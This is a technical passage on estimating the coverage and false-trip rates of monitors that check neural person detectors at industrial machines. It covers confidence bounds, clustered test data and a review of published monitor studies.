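In the earlier example of one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours, 90% coverage and one false trip per shift, there are 125 false trips in 1,000 hours, and 0.7% of all trips are genuine. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year would see about 225 false trips and one or two genuine ones.

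Better coverage hardly changes the share of trips that are genuine, which is 0.8% even at 99% coverage. A better detector lowers the share, because a tenth as many misses means a tenth as many genuine trips among the same 125 false ones. For half of the trips to be genuine, false trips would have to fall to one per 1,100 hours.

*A GRU-Based Model for Detecting Common Accidents of Construction Workers* reports a similar result on construction sites. Thirty-five workers on three river-bank conservation projects and one building project used a system that raises an alarm when someone stumbles, falls or loses consciousness. No accident happened during the trial, and the system gave many false alarms.

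### Why operators bypass safeguards

Frequent needless stops can also reduce safety, because people switch off devices that get in their way. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a German survey, run between 2020 and 2022, in which 839 people, most of them safety professionals, estimated that workers had bypassed the safeguards on 27% of machines, permanently on 10% and for certain tasks on 17%. The usual reason was that a safeguard slowed the work down or prevented it, and 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as a typical occasion. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports an earlier survey of 940 questionnaires, which estimated that 14% of protective devices were bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily.

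These figures are experts' estimates, and the answers in the later survey varied widely. 15% of respondents said that workers often or permanently bypassed light barriers and similar devices, compared with 45% for movable guards. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers and similar devices hindering work less. Workers might also tolerate a monitor that rarely trips, but probably not one that trips every ten minutes. Neither survey counted false trips, so they can't show how many per shift are too many.

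*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that frequent false alarms lower operators' trust, and that operators respond more slowly or less often. In hospitals, where 80% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, staff disable, silence or ignore them, according to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*. A monitor that stops the machine automatically doesn't depend on a quick response, but someone can still press the reset button without looking, or disconnect the monitor.

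A disconnected monitor catches nothing. If operators bypass it for a share b of the operating hours, and misses are equally likely in those hours, the coverage in practice is

(1 − b) × C

Suppose one threshold gives 95% coverage with ten false trips per shift, and operators bypass the monitor 20% of the time. Another gives 85% with one false trip per shift, and they bypass it 5% of the time. After accounting for bypassing, the first catches 76% of misses and the second 81%. The loss from bypassing may be larger than this, because people bypass safeguards during troubleshooting, when they stand close to the machine. The plant should log the hours in which the monitor is off.

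### Coverage as a curve

One threshold gives one coverage figure, and a plant manager may reasonably ask how coverage would change if the plant allowed slightly more or fewer false trips. The tester can answer with a curve of coverage against false trips per shift, with false trips on a logarithmic scale. The table gives points from such a curve for an invented monitor and 100 test misses.

| False trips per shift | Misses caught out of 100 |
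|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 71 |
| 1 | 78 |
| 3 | 84 |
| 10 | 87 |

Allowing three false trips per shift instead of one catches six more misses in every hundred. In a cell that runs around the clock with one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours, that is about one extra catch every two years, for roughly 2,200 extra stops a year. Whether the extra catches are worth the stops depends on the injury the arm could cause.

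The curve should cover only false-trip rates that the plant might accept and that the recording can support. A monitor with 0.1 false trips per shift trips falsely about once in 80 operating hours, so the left end of the curve would rest on a single event. The tester should mark the point frozen in advance on the curve. The tester should also state the operating hours, the number of misses, the detector's confidence threshold and any rule about consecutive alarms beside it.

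Only the marked point has passed the false-trip test on fresh data. If the manager prefers another point after seeing the curve, the tester has to freeze the new threshold and confirm its false-trip rate on new recordings. Each coverage value is also estimated from a limited number of misses, so it needs a confidence bound.

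## Confidence bounds on the coverage estimate

Suppose a detector misses 30 people in a test and the monitor catches 27 of those misses. The estimated coverage is 90%, but a monitor that catches only 80% of misses in the long run would catch at least 27 of 30 in about one test in eight. A safety calculation should therefore use a lower confidence bound, a value that the true coverage exceeds with stated confidence. For 27 catches out of 30, the bound at 95% confidence is about 76%.

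### The exact bound

The usual calculation assumes that the misses are independent and that the monitor catches each one with the same probability C. The number of catches among n misses then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k catches is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × C^k × (1 − C)^(n − k)

If a monitor catches k of n misses, the exact bound, or Clopper-Pearson bound (1934), is the coverage at which it would catch k or more in only 5% of tests. For 27 catches in 30 misses, the bound is 76.1%, and a monitor with lower coverage would catch 27 or more in fewer than 5% of tests. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) gives the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution, which you can compute in a spreadsheet with BETA.INV(0.05, k, n − k + 1).

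If the monitor catches all n misses, the calculation reduces to solving C^n = 0.05, so

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 misses this gives 90.5%. The rule of three, a shortcut used by quality engineers, puts the highest plausible failure rate after n tests without a failure at 3/n. In the examples from Quality Digest (2017), 30 such tests support a success rate of at least 90%, and 300 support at least 99%.

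The 95% describes the method rather than any single result. If many testers used the method on many monitors, at most one in twenty would report a bound above the monitor's true coverage. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves this for every sample size and every true value. The error rate is usually a little below 5% because the number of catches is a whole number. With 29 detector misses, a monitor with exactly 90% coverage gets a bound above 90% only if it catches all of them, which happens in 4.7% of tests.

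### How many misses a claim needs

The table shows how many independent detector misses a tester needs to support each coverage claim at 95% confidence, depending on how many of those misses the monitor fails to catch. The three claims are the lower limits of the low, medium and high bands of diagnostic coverage in ISO 13849-1.

| Claimed coverage | No uncaught misses | 1 uncaught miss | 2 uncaught misses |
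|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A monitor with 95% coverage has only a 23% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires it to catch all 29 detector misses. It has a 41% chance of passing the test with 61 misses, which allows up to two to go uncaught. For a 90% chance of passing, a monitor needs 99.6% coverage in the smallest test and 98.2% in the larger one.

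As with false trips, the tester must choose the column before starting. If the tester plans for 29 misses, extends the test to 46 if one goes uncaught, and extends it to 61 if a second does, a monitor with exactly 90% coverage passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

The exact bound holds even when a tester records for a fixed month and can't know in advance how many misses will turn up. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows this for a related problem, in which auditors estimate how many relevant items a search has kept. Stopping the recording early because the results look good would invalidate the bound.

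### Wilson and Bayesian bounds

Other methods give slightly higher bounds from the same data. The simplest treats the estimate as following a bell curve. The Wilson method also uses a bell curve, but calculates the spread from the candidate value of C rather than the estimate. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believed about C before the test, and updates it with the results. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (2026) does this for the recall of database queries, with a prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

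| Method | 27 of 30 caught | 30 of 30 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 76.1% | 90.5% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 76.8% | 90.8% |
| Wilson | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Simple bell curve | 81.0% | 100% |

The normal approximation is unusable here because it gives a lower bound of 100% when a monitor catches 30 out of 30 detector misses, and 30 catches don't show that it catches everything. The Bayesian bound with a flat prior equals the exact bound for a test with one more miss, also caught. To support a claim of 90% coverage, it therefore needs 28 misses, all caught, while the exact bound needs 29. The Wilson method needs only 25, but a monitor with exactly 90% coverage catches all 25 in 7% of tests, so the method's error rate is above the stated 5%.

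A tester could justify a higher Bayesian bound with a prior that favours high coverage, for example if an earlier version of the monitor did well. The bound would then depend partly on how similar the two versions are. For a safety claim, the exact bound is easier to defend, and it needs only one more detector miss than the flat prior does.

### Frames are not independent

All these methods need independent misses, which frames from one episode are not. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with the design effect. If a test has n frames in groups of m, and any two frames from the same group have correlation ρ, the frames are worth about

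n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a test has 300 missed frames in 30 episodes of ten, the correlation is 0.8, and the monitor trips on every frame. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 300 frames are worth about 37 independent misses. The bound drops from 99% to about 92%.

| Assumed correlation within an episode | Independent misses | Lower bound if the monitor catches all |
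|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 94.7% |
| 0.8 | 37 | 92.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 90.5% |

The tester can't estimate the correlation from this test, because the monitor tripped on every frame and left no variation to measure. The estimate would have to come from other recordings, in which the monitor missed some frames. Without them, the safe choice is to count episodes rather than frames, which gives a lower bound of 90.5%. The safety calculation also needs coverage per episode.

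Frame counts are even less informative when episodes differ in length. In the invented log with eight episodes and 400 missed frames, one worker's episode accounts for 300 of the frames. If the monitor catches either all or none of the missed frames in each episode, the share of frames caught is about as uncertain as an estimate from fewer than two episodes of equal length.

Episodes can be correlated too. The monitor may do badly on one worker's overalls every time he appears, and throughout one hall because of its lighting. If 30 episodes come from ten people, three each, and two episodes of the same person have correlation 0.5, they carry as much information as 15 independent misses. If the monitor caught all 30, the bound would be 82%.

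### Resampling by episode, person or site

When the monitor has failed to catch some misses, the tester can use the cluster bootstrap to estimate from the data how much clustering affects the confidence bounds.

1. List the clusters, for instance the 20 people who appear in the test.
2. Draw 20 people at random from the list, allowing repeats, and calculate coverage from all the misses of the people drawn.
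3. Repeat this several thousand times. The value that 5% of the results fall below is an approximate 95% lower bound.

Suppose the detector misses each of the 20 people ten times. The monitor catches all ten misses for 18 of them but only two of the ten for each of the other two, who wear the same grey overalls, so coverage is 92%. Treating the 200 misses as independent gives a lower bound of 88%, and resampling by person gives 84%.

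The cluster should be the largest unit for which the claim covers untested examples. For a claim about everyone who will ever work in one hall, the tester resamples people. A claim that extends to other halls requires resampling halls, and few testers have data from enough of them.

Resampling is unreliable in two situations. If the monitor caught every miss, every resample also gives 100% coverage, so the bound is 100%. If there are few clusters, the sample may lack the difficult ones. Suppose one worker in five wears clothing that causes the monitor to catch only half of the detector's misses of that worker, while it catches all misses of the others. True coverage is then 90%. A test with five people includes no such worker about a third of the time, and resampling then reports a bound of 100%. The bound is therefore too high in at least about a third of tests, instead of the intended one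 in 20.

In either case the tester can use the exact bound, with one miss chosen at random from each person. If the monitor caught all the chosen misses, the bound is 55% with five people and 74% with ten. Ten misses from each of five people therefore can't establish the 60% that the low band requires for people in general, but one miss from each of six people can.

### A bound for the weighted estimate

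A staged or enriched test set needs weights, and the weights are uncertain too. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 90% of misses in dim light and 30% of misses where a box partly hid the worker. Boxes accounted for 18 of 20 recorded misses, so the weighted estimate was 36%. Suppose the two rates come from 100 independent staged misses of each kind.

The tester needs three limits, a lower one for each coverage rate and an upper one for the share of box misses, where the monitor does worse. All three must hold at once. If each has a one-in-sixty chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most three in sixty, or 5%. This rule is the union bound, and it holds however the three errors are related. Writing L for a lower limit and U for an upper one,

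C_L = w_U × c_box,L + (1 − w_U) × c_dim,L

The limits are 99% for w_U, 21% for c_box,L and 82% for c_dim,L, so the bound is about 21%. If the tester knew the weights exactly, the bound would be 27%.

In this case the tester would do better to ignore the weights and report the smallest of the strata's separate 95% lower bounds, which is 22%. That bound is valid for any mix of strata and doesn't need the union bound. The weights start to help when they are estimated from more recorded misses. If 180 out of 200 misses involved a box, the weighted bound would be 24%.

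Claiming only the lower bound for the worst stratum gives a low figure when the strata are small. For example, if a test has five misses in each of 108 staged situations and the monitor catches all 540, the bound is only 55%, because it is based on five misses. Testers can merge situations in which they expect similar coverage, but they have to do so before seeing the results.

Splitting the 5% between several limits is cautious, but it seldom changes the outcome. *SafeRestore* (2026) studies software that restores degraded industrial images for a detector, and it uses exact bounds to limit two error rates at once. When its sensitivity analysis removed the split, the largest bound moved by about one percentage point. Replacing the exact bound with the Wilson limit moved it by less, and neither change let a failing version pass.

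### Reporting the best of many monitors

An engineer who reports the best of many versions can't use the ordinary bound. In the earlier example, where 20 versions independently catch 80% of misses, the best one catches at least 28 of the 30 test misses about 60% of the time. The exact bound for 28 out of 30 is 80.5%, so the reported bound would exceed the true coverage about 60% of the time instead of at most 5%.

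The union bound also corrects for this. With 20 versions, the tester divides the 5% by 20 and calculates each bound with an error rate of 0.25%. The bound for 28 out of 30 falls to about 70%. If the monitor catches every miss, the tester needs 57 misses instead of 29 to claim 90% coverage. This number grows slowly with the number of versions, and 400 versions would require only 86 misses. The correction must count every version that the engineers scored on those misses, including the ones they abandoned. When versions behave alike, the correction is stricter than necessary, so collecting a fresh set of 29 misses for the chosen version is often less work.

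Dividing by the number of versions does not make the bound valid if engineers look at the uncaught misses, change the monitor to catch them, and retest it on the same set. Those misses have become training data, so a valid bound requires new misses.

Choosing the monitor's threshold on the test misses causes the same bias. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) addresses this bias in privacy audits, where auditors attack a model and use the attack's error rates to estimate how much the model reveals about the people in its training data. If the auditors fix the attack's threshold in advance, the exact bound remains valid, but a threshold chosen blindly may give a very weak result. A monitor's tester avoids this drawback because the false-trip budget already determines the threshold.

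### Combining coverage with the miss rate

A safety case needs an upper bound on the rate of uncaught misses, λ × (1 − C), and both λ and C are estimates. Suppose a plant records 100,000 approaches to the machine, the detector misses 30 people, and the monitor catches 27 of those misses. The estimated rate is 0.3 uncaught misses per 10,000 approaches.

One way to get an upper limit on the rate of uncaught misses is to bound the miss rate and the fraction of misses the monitor fails to catch separately, then multiply the bounds. Each bound needs 97.5% confidence for both to hold with 95% confidence. At that level, the 30 misses are compatible with a long-run average of up to 42.8 per 100,000 approaches, and the monitor may fail to catch as many as 26.5% of misses. The product is about 11 uncaught misses per 100,000 approaches.

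It is simpler to count only the three uncaught misses. For three events, the 95% upper confidence limit on the long-run average is 7.75, which gives a limit of about 0.8 per 10,000 approaches. This is lower than the limit from multiplying because multiplying sets both factors to their worst-case values at once, while the direct count uses the whole 5% error allowance for a single limit.

The two-factor route helps only when coverage is estimated from an enriched set with many more misses. Suppose the same plant also stages 300 independent misses that represent the real ones well, and the monitor catches 270. The upper limit on 1 − C falls to about 14%, and the product to about 0.6 per 10,000. More staged misses would help only a little, because even if the tester knew C was exactly 90%, the uncertainty in λ would keep the product above 0.4 per 10,000.

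The advantage is much larger for demanding targets. At 20 approaches an hour, 100,000 approaches take 5,000 hours. To show directly that the rate of uncaught misses is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the plant would need about 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years of continuous operation. Using the miss rate from the 5,000 hours already recorded, the plant could show the same thing if the monitor caught all of about 3,160 independent staged misses. That is a lot of staging, but a company could do it. The result would depend on how well the staged misses represent real ones.

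A small uncertainty in coverage can become a large uncertainty in a system's predicted time to failure. Arlat and colleagues injected faults into one node of a four-node computer network. In the best configuration, 18 of the 4,019 faults that had caused an error got past the protection, so the estimated coverage was 99.55%, with 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%. They combined these figures with the node failure rate in a model of the network. Under optimistic assumptions, the network's predicted time to first failure was 2,000 times that of a single node, but the confidence limits on coverage gave a range of 800 to 4,000 times.

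### A worked case from the railways

Peleska and colleagues estimate the chance that a network on a driverless freight train overlooks an obstacle. The calculation has the same form as one for a monitor's coverage. They assume an error rate of about 4%, which the train could tolerate because several detection channels work together.

Their simplest plan is to show the network n independent images of obstacles and count the failures. They want to be 99.9% confident that the true error rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points above the estimate p. They use a bell-curve approximation with a small correction:

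upper limit = p + 1/(2n) + 3.09 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.04, this requires 367,702 images. The approximation is safe at that size, but not for a monitor test. If a monitor caught 30 of 30 misses, the same formula at 95% confidence, with 1.645 in place of 3.09, would put the upper limit on the fraction of misses that go uncaught at 1.7%, while the exact method gives 9.5%.

Peleska and colleagues think the crucial problem with this plan is that the images may not be independent. Pictures of a fallen tree and a parked car look different to a person, but the network may process them in much the same way. This objection is strong when testers choose the images by hand, but if they drew them at random from real operation, the results would be independent however the network worked. Random sampling would require recordings that contain obstacles, and no public collection of such railway images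 existed at the time of their paper.

They therefore propose a plan that uses the classes into which their analysis divides the possible images. Testers draw random batches, each large enough to contain every known class, and use the differences between the batches' error rates to set an upper limit on the total error rate. Their example uses invented data with 165 classes of overlooked obstacles and a total error rate of 2%. A batch needed about 52,600 images on average to contain every class, and 90,000 were enough every time in their simulations. Five batches of 90,000, or 450,000 images, gave an upper limit of 2.09% at 99.9% confidence.

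This limit also depends on independence. Testers fill the batches at random from one collection, so if the collection has 450 scenes with 1,000 nearly identical frames each, every batch contains all the scenes in similar proportions. The batches then agree closely even though the test covers only 450 scenes. If testers drew each batch from different days or different stretches of track, the disagreement between batches would reflect the clustering.

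Peleska and colleagues also estimate how common a class of images could be if no batch has ever contained it, which would be useful for monitors. They assume that the network fails on all such images. In their example, simulations led them to conclude that such a class could make up at most about one image in 100,000.

A monitor test has far fewer cases, so unseen situations take up a much larger share. If 20 recorded misses all involve dim light or a box, then at 97.5% confidence up to 17% of the plant's misses could be of some other kind. The worst-stratum bound from the earlier example is 21% when recalculated at 97.5%. If the monitor catches none of the unseen kinds, that bound applies to only the remaining 83% of misses, and the overall bound falls to about 18%.

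The tolerable miss rate of 4% for the train comes from a risk model in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023). Each module combines a neural network with conventional image processing, and either can report an obstacle. If each overlooks 4% of obstacles independently, the module overlooks 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. Three independent modules have to agree that the track is clear, and the model assumes two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day. The rate of overlooked obstacles is then 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, far below the limit of 10⁻⁷. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its inputs give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

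The model assumes that the second channel, viewed as a monitor, catches 96% of the first channel's misses because it finds 96% of all obstacles. A distant obstacle in poor light is hard for both channels, so the true figure is probably lower. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to check independence by comparing which pixels each channel relied on. Counting how many of one channel's misses the other catches would be more direct. With three independent modules, the system would meet the limit if the second channel caught at least 73% of the first one's misses. Ten independent misses, all caught, would be enough to show that at 95% confidence.

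Whether the three modules fail independently matters far more. If they all missed the same obstacles, the rate would be that of a single module, which is more than a thousand times the limit.

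## Published coverage figures and what they show

Most studies that score a monitor on a detector's real misses report something other than coverage, such as AUROC or a correlation, but many publish enough counts to calculate coverage. When results are counted per image, coverage is the share of images with a miss that the monitor flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without a miss that it flagged.

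### Body parts as a check on a person detector

*Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest counts. It comes from Fraunhofer IKS, the institute with the robot cell. A person who is hard to recognise as a whole may still have a clearly visible hand or foot, so the monitor uses a second network to look for eight body parts, including the head, torso and hands. If the box around a body part has little or no overlap with any of the detector's person boxes, the monitor flags a missed person.

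For comparison, the team replaced the body-part network with a second, separately trained person detector. They also tried a single network trained to find both people and parts. They ran each arrangement with three detector designs on 11,691 photographs of people from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The FCOS detector missed at least one person in 3,885 of the photographs, about a third.

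The table gives coverage and false-alarm rates calculated from the published counts.

| Detector design | Second person detector | Separate body-part network | One network for people and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% at 0.7% | 44% at 6.3% | 52% at 4.5% |
| YOLOX | 20% at 1.3% | 40% at 2.7% | 45% at 3.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% at 0.3% | 42% at 5.6% | 52% at 6.2% |

The second person detector caught very few failures, probably because two networks trained on the same task and images tend to miss the same people. The third column isn't strictly comparable with the other two because the combined network is also a different person detector with its own misses.

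The body-part network looks more than four times as good as the second person detector with FCOS, but it also raised nine times as many false alarms (495 compared with 55). The two monitors were working at different operating points because the team tuned them without fixing a false-alarm rate. The team set each network's confidence threshold to the value that best balanced misses against false boxes, then chose the overlap limit that gave the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, a single score that combines all four outcomes.

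A like-for-like comparison would lower the second detector's threshold until it also raised false alarms on 6.3% of the images without a miss. The published counts allow only a rough estimate of its coverage at that threshold. Adding alarms at random would bring coverage to 15%, so the detector should do at least that well. If its scores followed the bell-curve model used earlier for AUROC, coverage would rise to about 35%. The same model gives 29% for YOLOX and 27% for Cascade R-CNN. The body-part check would then still have higher coverage, but by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points rather than by a factor of four or more.

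The correlation coefficient is also a poor guide for setting a plant's threshold, because the best setting depends on how common misses are. A third of the test photographs contained a miss. In a plant with one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours, the same criterion would give a much stricter threshold, with lower coverage.

Schwaiger and colleagues don't say which images they used to choose the overlap limit. If they used the test photographs, the figures are somewhat optimistic, but the bias should be small because they tuned only one or two settings on thousands of misses. Sampling error is also small. If the photographs are treated as independent, 1,698 catches out of 3,885 give a lower confidence bound of 42%. On 2,971 photographs from a second collection, PASCAL VOC, the separate body-part network caught between 33% and 43% of the images with a miss, at false-alarm rates of 3% to 8%.

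### Missed people instead of flagged images

An image can count as caught even if the monitor reacted to something other than the person the detector missed, such as a hand on a poster. Schwaiger and colleagues therefore scored the monitors a second time, giving credit only if a flagged body part lay on the missed person.

The balance is the number of missed people the monitor located minus the number of "ghost" parts, which are flagged parts that belonged to nobody. The balance for the separate body-part network was up to nine times that of the second person detector on COCO, and up to five times on PASCAL VOC.

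A ninefold increase in the balance can correspond to a much smaller reduction in missed people than the abstract's "by factors of up to 9" suggests. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 people, the second detector locates 50 of them and the body-part network locates 450, with no ghosts. The balance is nine times as large for the body-part network, but the number of people still missed falls only from 950 to 550.

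The team also tested whether body parts could expose the opposite error, a person box where there is nobody. This worked badly. The version with a second person detector discarded more boxes around real people than false ones, so a plant that used it to cancel needless stops would create new misses. Training one network on people and parts together was more useful. With FCOS, it cut the number of photographs with at least one false box from 1,478 to 943, which in a plant would mean fewer needless stops.

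### A predictor trained on labelled misses

Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on labelled misses. It compares two descriptions of the same image, one from inside the YOLOv8 detector and one from DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabelled pictures. The monitor's training makes the two descriptions agree when the detector finds everyone, so a large disagreement triggers the alarm.

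The team set the threshold on separate photographs to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, then applied it unchanged to the test set. Their main result is the detector's recall, the share of people it found, on the images the monitor accepted. This was 84.5%, compared with 64.3% on all the images.

Those two figures put a floor under coverage. Take 1,000 people, of whom the detector finds 643 and misses 357. In the accepted images it misses 155 people for every 845 it finds. Even if all 643 found people were in accepted images, those images could contain at most 643 × 155/845, or 118, missed people. The other 239 must have been in images that the monitor flagged, so it caught at least 67% of the missed people. In general, if recall is R₀ before monitoring and R₁ among accepted images,

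C ≥ 1 − [R₀(1 − R₁)] / [R₁(1 − R₀)]

The true figure is higher if the flagged images also contained people the detector found. This is likely, because photographs with a missed person often show several people. Zimmermann and colleagues summarise the result as 56.6% fewer overlooked people. That number is the relative drop in the share of people missed, from 35.7% to 15.5%, not coverage.

The same formula puts coverage at 19% or more for a classifier trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features of the image. This classifier is a fairer comparison than the out-of-distribution scores, and its result suggests that the detector's internal activations carry much of the useful information. On pictures of rain, snow and fog, recall among accepted images rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, which guarantees coverage of at least 22%. The test reused the threshold from the ordinary photographs,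 so the false-alarm rate in bad weather may not be 5%.

Running DINO on every image adds a delay that the team hasn't measured. For video, the team suggests checking only every few frames, which would use up part of the credit window.

### Missed road users in laser scans

Other monitors rely entirely on activity inside the detector. Schwaiger and colleagues describe an early one, published by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub in 2019. They trained a traffic-sign detector, then used its internal features to train a second network to detect when the first had missed a sign. Later work by the same group predicted a detector's average precision over a run of frames. That is a useful summary of performance, but a machine needs a yes-or-no alarm.

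Researchers then built monitors for detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They found that a detector's early layers give more information about its misses than its final layers. These monitors judged each scan separately. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses four successive scans, covering 1.5 seconds, because a road user often disappears gradually behind something. For each channel in two early stages of the detector, it records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activity in each scan, then feeds these statistics to a small network.

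The test used 150 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. A scan counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. There were 918 errors in 6,019 scans. A reported position could be up to 3 metres off and still count as a detection, a tolerance far too large for a robot cell.

TRIM's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor without memory. The published false-alarm rates show what this means at a threshold:

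| Coverage of error scans | Scans without an error that TRIM flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

When TRIM caught half of the error scans (459), it also flagged about 1,220 of the 5,101 good ones. At 99% coverage, every version the team tested flagged over 90% of the good scans, barely better than flagging at random. The team presents TRIM as a lightweight additional signal and explicitly not as a safety mechanism on its own.

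A monitor that tripped when the detector's highest confidence in a scan was low did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. The team's explanation is that scans with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector is sure about.

Yatbaz and colleagues report a spread of 0.003 for the AUROC, but this is the variation between three training runs tested on the same scenes, so it doesn't show how the result would change with different scenes. Scans from one scene resemble each other, so the 918 errors amount to far fewer independent misses. The AUROC of 0.736 on the scenes the team used to choose its settings gives a better hint of how much the result varies between scenes. It differs from the AUROC on the test scenes by ten times the reported spread and nearly twice the gain from memory, although some of this gap may come from choosing the settings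 on those scenes.

Results varied much more between training runs when the alarm threshold was fixed. At a predicted error probability of 0.5, coverage averaged 66% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the false-alarm rate averaged 37% with a standard deviation of nine. For the false-alarm rates in the table, the team instead chose a threshold for each run from that run's test results. An engineer who retrained such a monitor and kept the old threshold could get very different coverage.

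When TRIM was trained to predict errors half a second ahead, its AUROC was about the same as for current errors, and it was only slightly lower at 1.5 seconds. Advance warning could help a machine that needs time to stop, but TRIM may only be recognising misses that have already begun, since a miss that has lasted a second will often last another. The paper acknowledges this possibility, and its labels don't mark when a miss starts.

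### Monitors that check the conditions

A monitor can also check whether the detector usually works in the current conditions, without using the detector's output. Torens and colleagues did this for a drone that looks for people on a landing site. Their monitor accepts images only if the drone's height, speed, camera angle and position are within set limits. On 587 labelled images with mannequins in place of people, the detector's recall was 51% overall and 87% within the limits. By the formula above, the monitor caught at least 84% of the missed mannequins.

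This is the highest floor among these studies, but it depends on the flight plan. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke the limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres when the maximum was 50, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. If a drone always stayed within the limits, this monitor would catch none of the detector's misses. The study also doesn't report how many images without a miss fell outside the limits, so the 84% comes without a false-alarm rate.

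Salvi and colleagues' monitor, which applies fuzzy rules to weather, light and image quality, had 4% coverage, hardly better than chance given its false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. A neural network trained on the same conditions appears to have caught 85% of the dozen or so missed cars directly ahead, but it needlessly flagged 77% of all images. The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The hazard removed and the hazard remaining should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector and the images don't change, but the totals for missed objects range from 0.40 to 0.47.

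The table below includes the activation monitor from the runway study by Dario and colleagues for comparison, although it uses the detector's internal activations. The 2,212 uncorrupted test images show 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. The team counted a runway as found only if the detector's box had an IoU above 0.7 with the true one, so some of the errors are slightly misplaced boxes rather than overlooked runways.

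### The figures side by side

The false-alarm rates below are shares of images or scans, not trips per shift.

| Monitor | Misses in the test | Coverage | False-alarm rate | Basis of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person detector, Schwaiger and colleagues (FCOS) | 3,885 photographs | 10% | 0.7% | highest correlation |
| Separate body-part network, same study | 3,885 photographs | 44% | 6.3% | highest correlation |
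| Comparison with DINO, Zimmermann and colleagues | about 3,850 people | at least 67% | 5% | separate images |
| TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues | 918 lidar scans | 50% | 24% | test results |
| Activation monitor, Dario and colleagues | about 440 runway images | 20% | 8% | range seen in training |
| Fuzzy rules, Salvi and colleagues | about 950 street images | 4% | 2.5% | learned rules |
| Flight limits, Torens and colleagues | about 335 mannequins | at least 84% | not reported | engineering judgement |

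The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different detectors and different definitions of a miss. A weak detector also leaves misses that are easier for its monitor to catch. For example, YOLOv8 missed more than a third of the people in the photographs, partly because the team ignored every box with a confidence below 0.5.

Some conclusions hold despite these differences. Comparison with DINO and the use of body parts both clearly beat chance, so a monitor can catch a substantial share of a detector's real misses. Both methods use information that the person detector didn't, either from another network or from extra labels. The weakest results come from the second detector trained for the same task and from the rules based on weather and light.

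Only one monitor with a known false-alarm rate of 5% or less reaches 60% coverage, the lower limit of the low band of diagnostic coverage. That figure is for people in photographs. To claim the low band for a safety function, a tester would need to show at least 60% coverage of dangerous misses in the plant.

### The distance to a factory floor

None of these figures comes from industrial video, and none was measured at a false-trip rate that a plant could accept. The lowest false-alarm rate in the table is 0.7%, from a monitor that caught one in ten of the detector's misses. On a camera running at ten frames a second, that rate would produce about 250 false alarms an hour if the frames were independent.

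The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of coverage at stricter thresholds. It fits TRIM's published results fairly well in the middle of the range, where it predicts 52% coverage at a false-alarm rate of 24% and 78% at 50%. At a rate of 0.1%, or one false alarm every 100 seconds, it predicts coverage of about 1% for TRIM, 9% for the FCOS network trained on people and parts together, and 16% for the comparison with DINO. All three estimates extend the curve well beyond the measured points, and the true values could be much higher. A body-part network's most confident hand detections may be correct nearly every time, in which case a strict threshold would reduce its coverage only slightly. Publishing coverage at low false-alarm rates would settle this, but measuring it takes far more images without a miss than these tests contain.

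Another problem is that every photograph in the body-part test shows people. In the Fraunhofer cell, a miss or a false alarm doesn't matter once the detector has found another worker, but the test counts both. The plant needs to know how the monitor behaves when the detector reports nobody, whether or not the hall is empty. A glove left on a pallet could keep triggering a body-part monitor in an empty hall, and the test would not reveal it.

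Work closer to real machines has so far supplied other kinds of evidence. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot workstation where a neural network reads a three-dimensional scan of the surroundings. If more than 0.1% of the zone around the robot appears occupied, the robot stops. If only the outer zone is occupied, it slows to 70% of its normal speed. The system intervened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload materials, and the paper calls it a factory-validated research prototype, not a certified safety system. The network acts as the detector here, so a monitor would have to check the network. The interventions show that the network reacts to people, but not how often it misses them, because a missed approach triggers no intervention.

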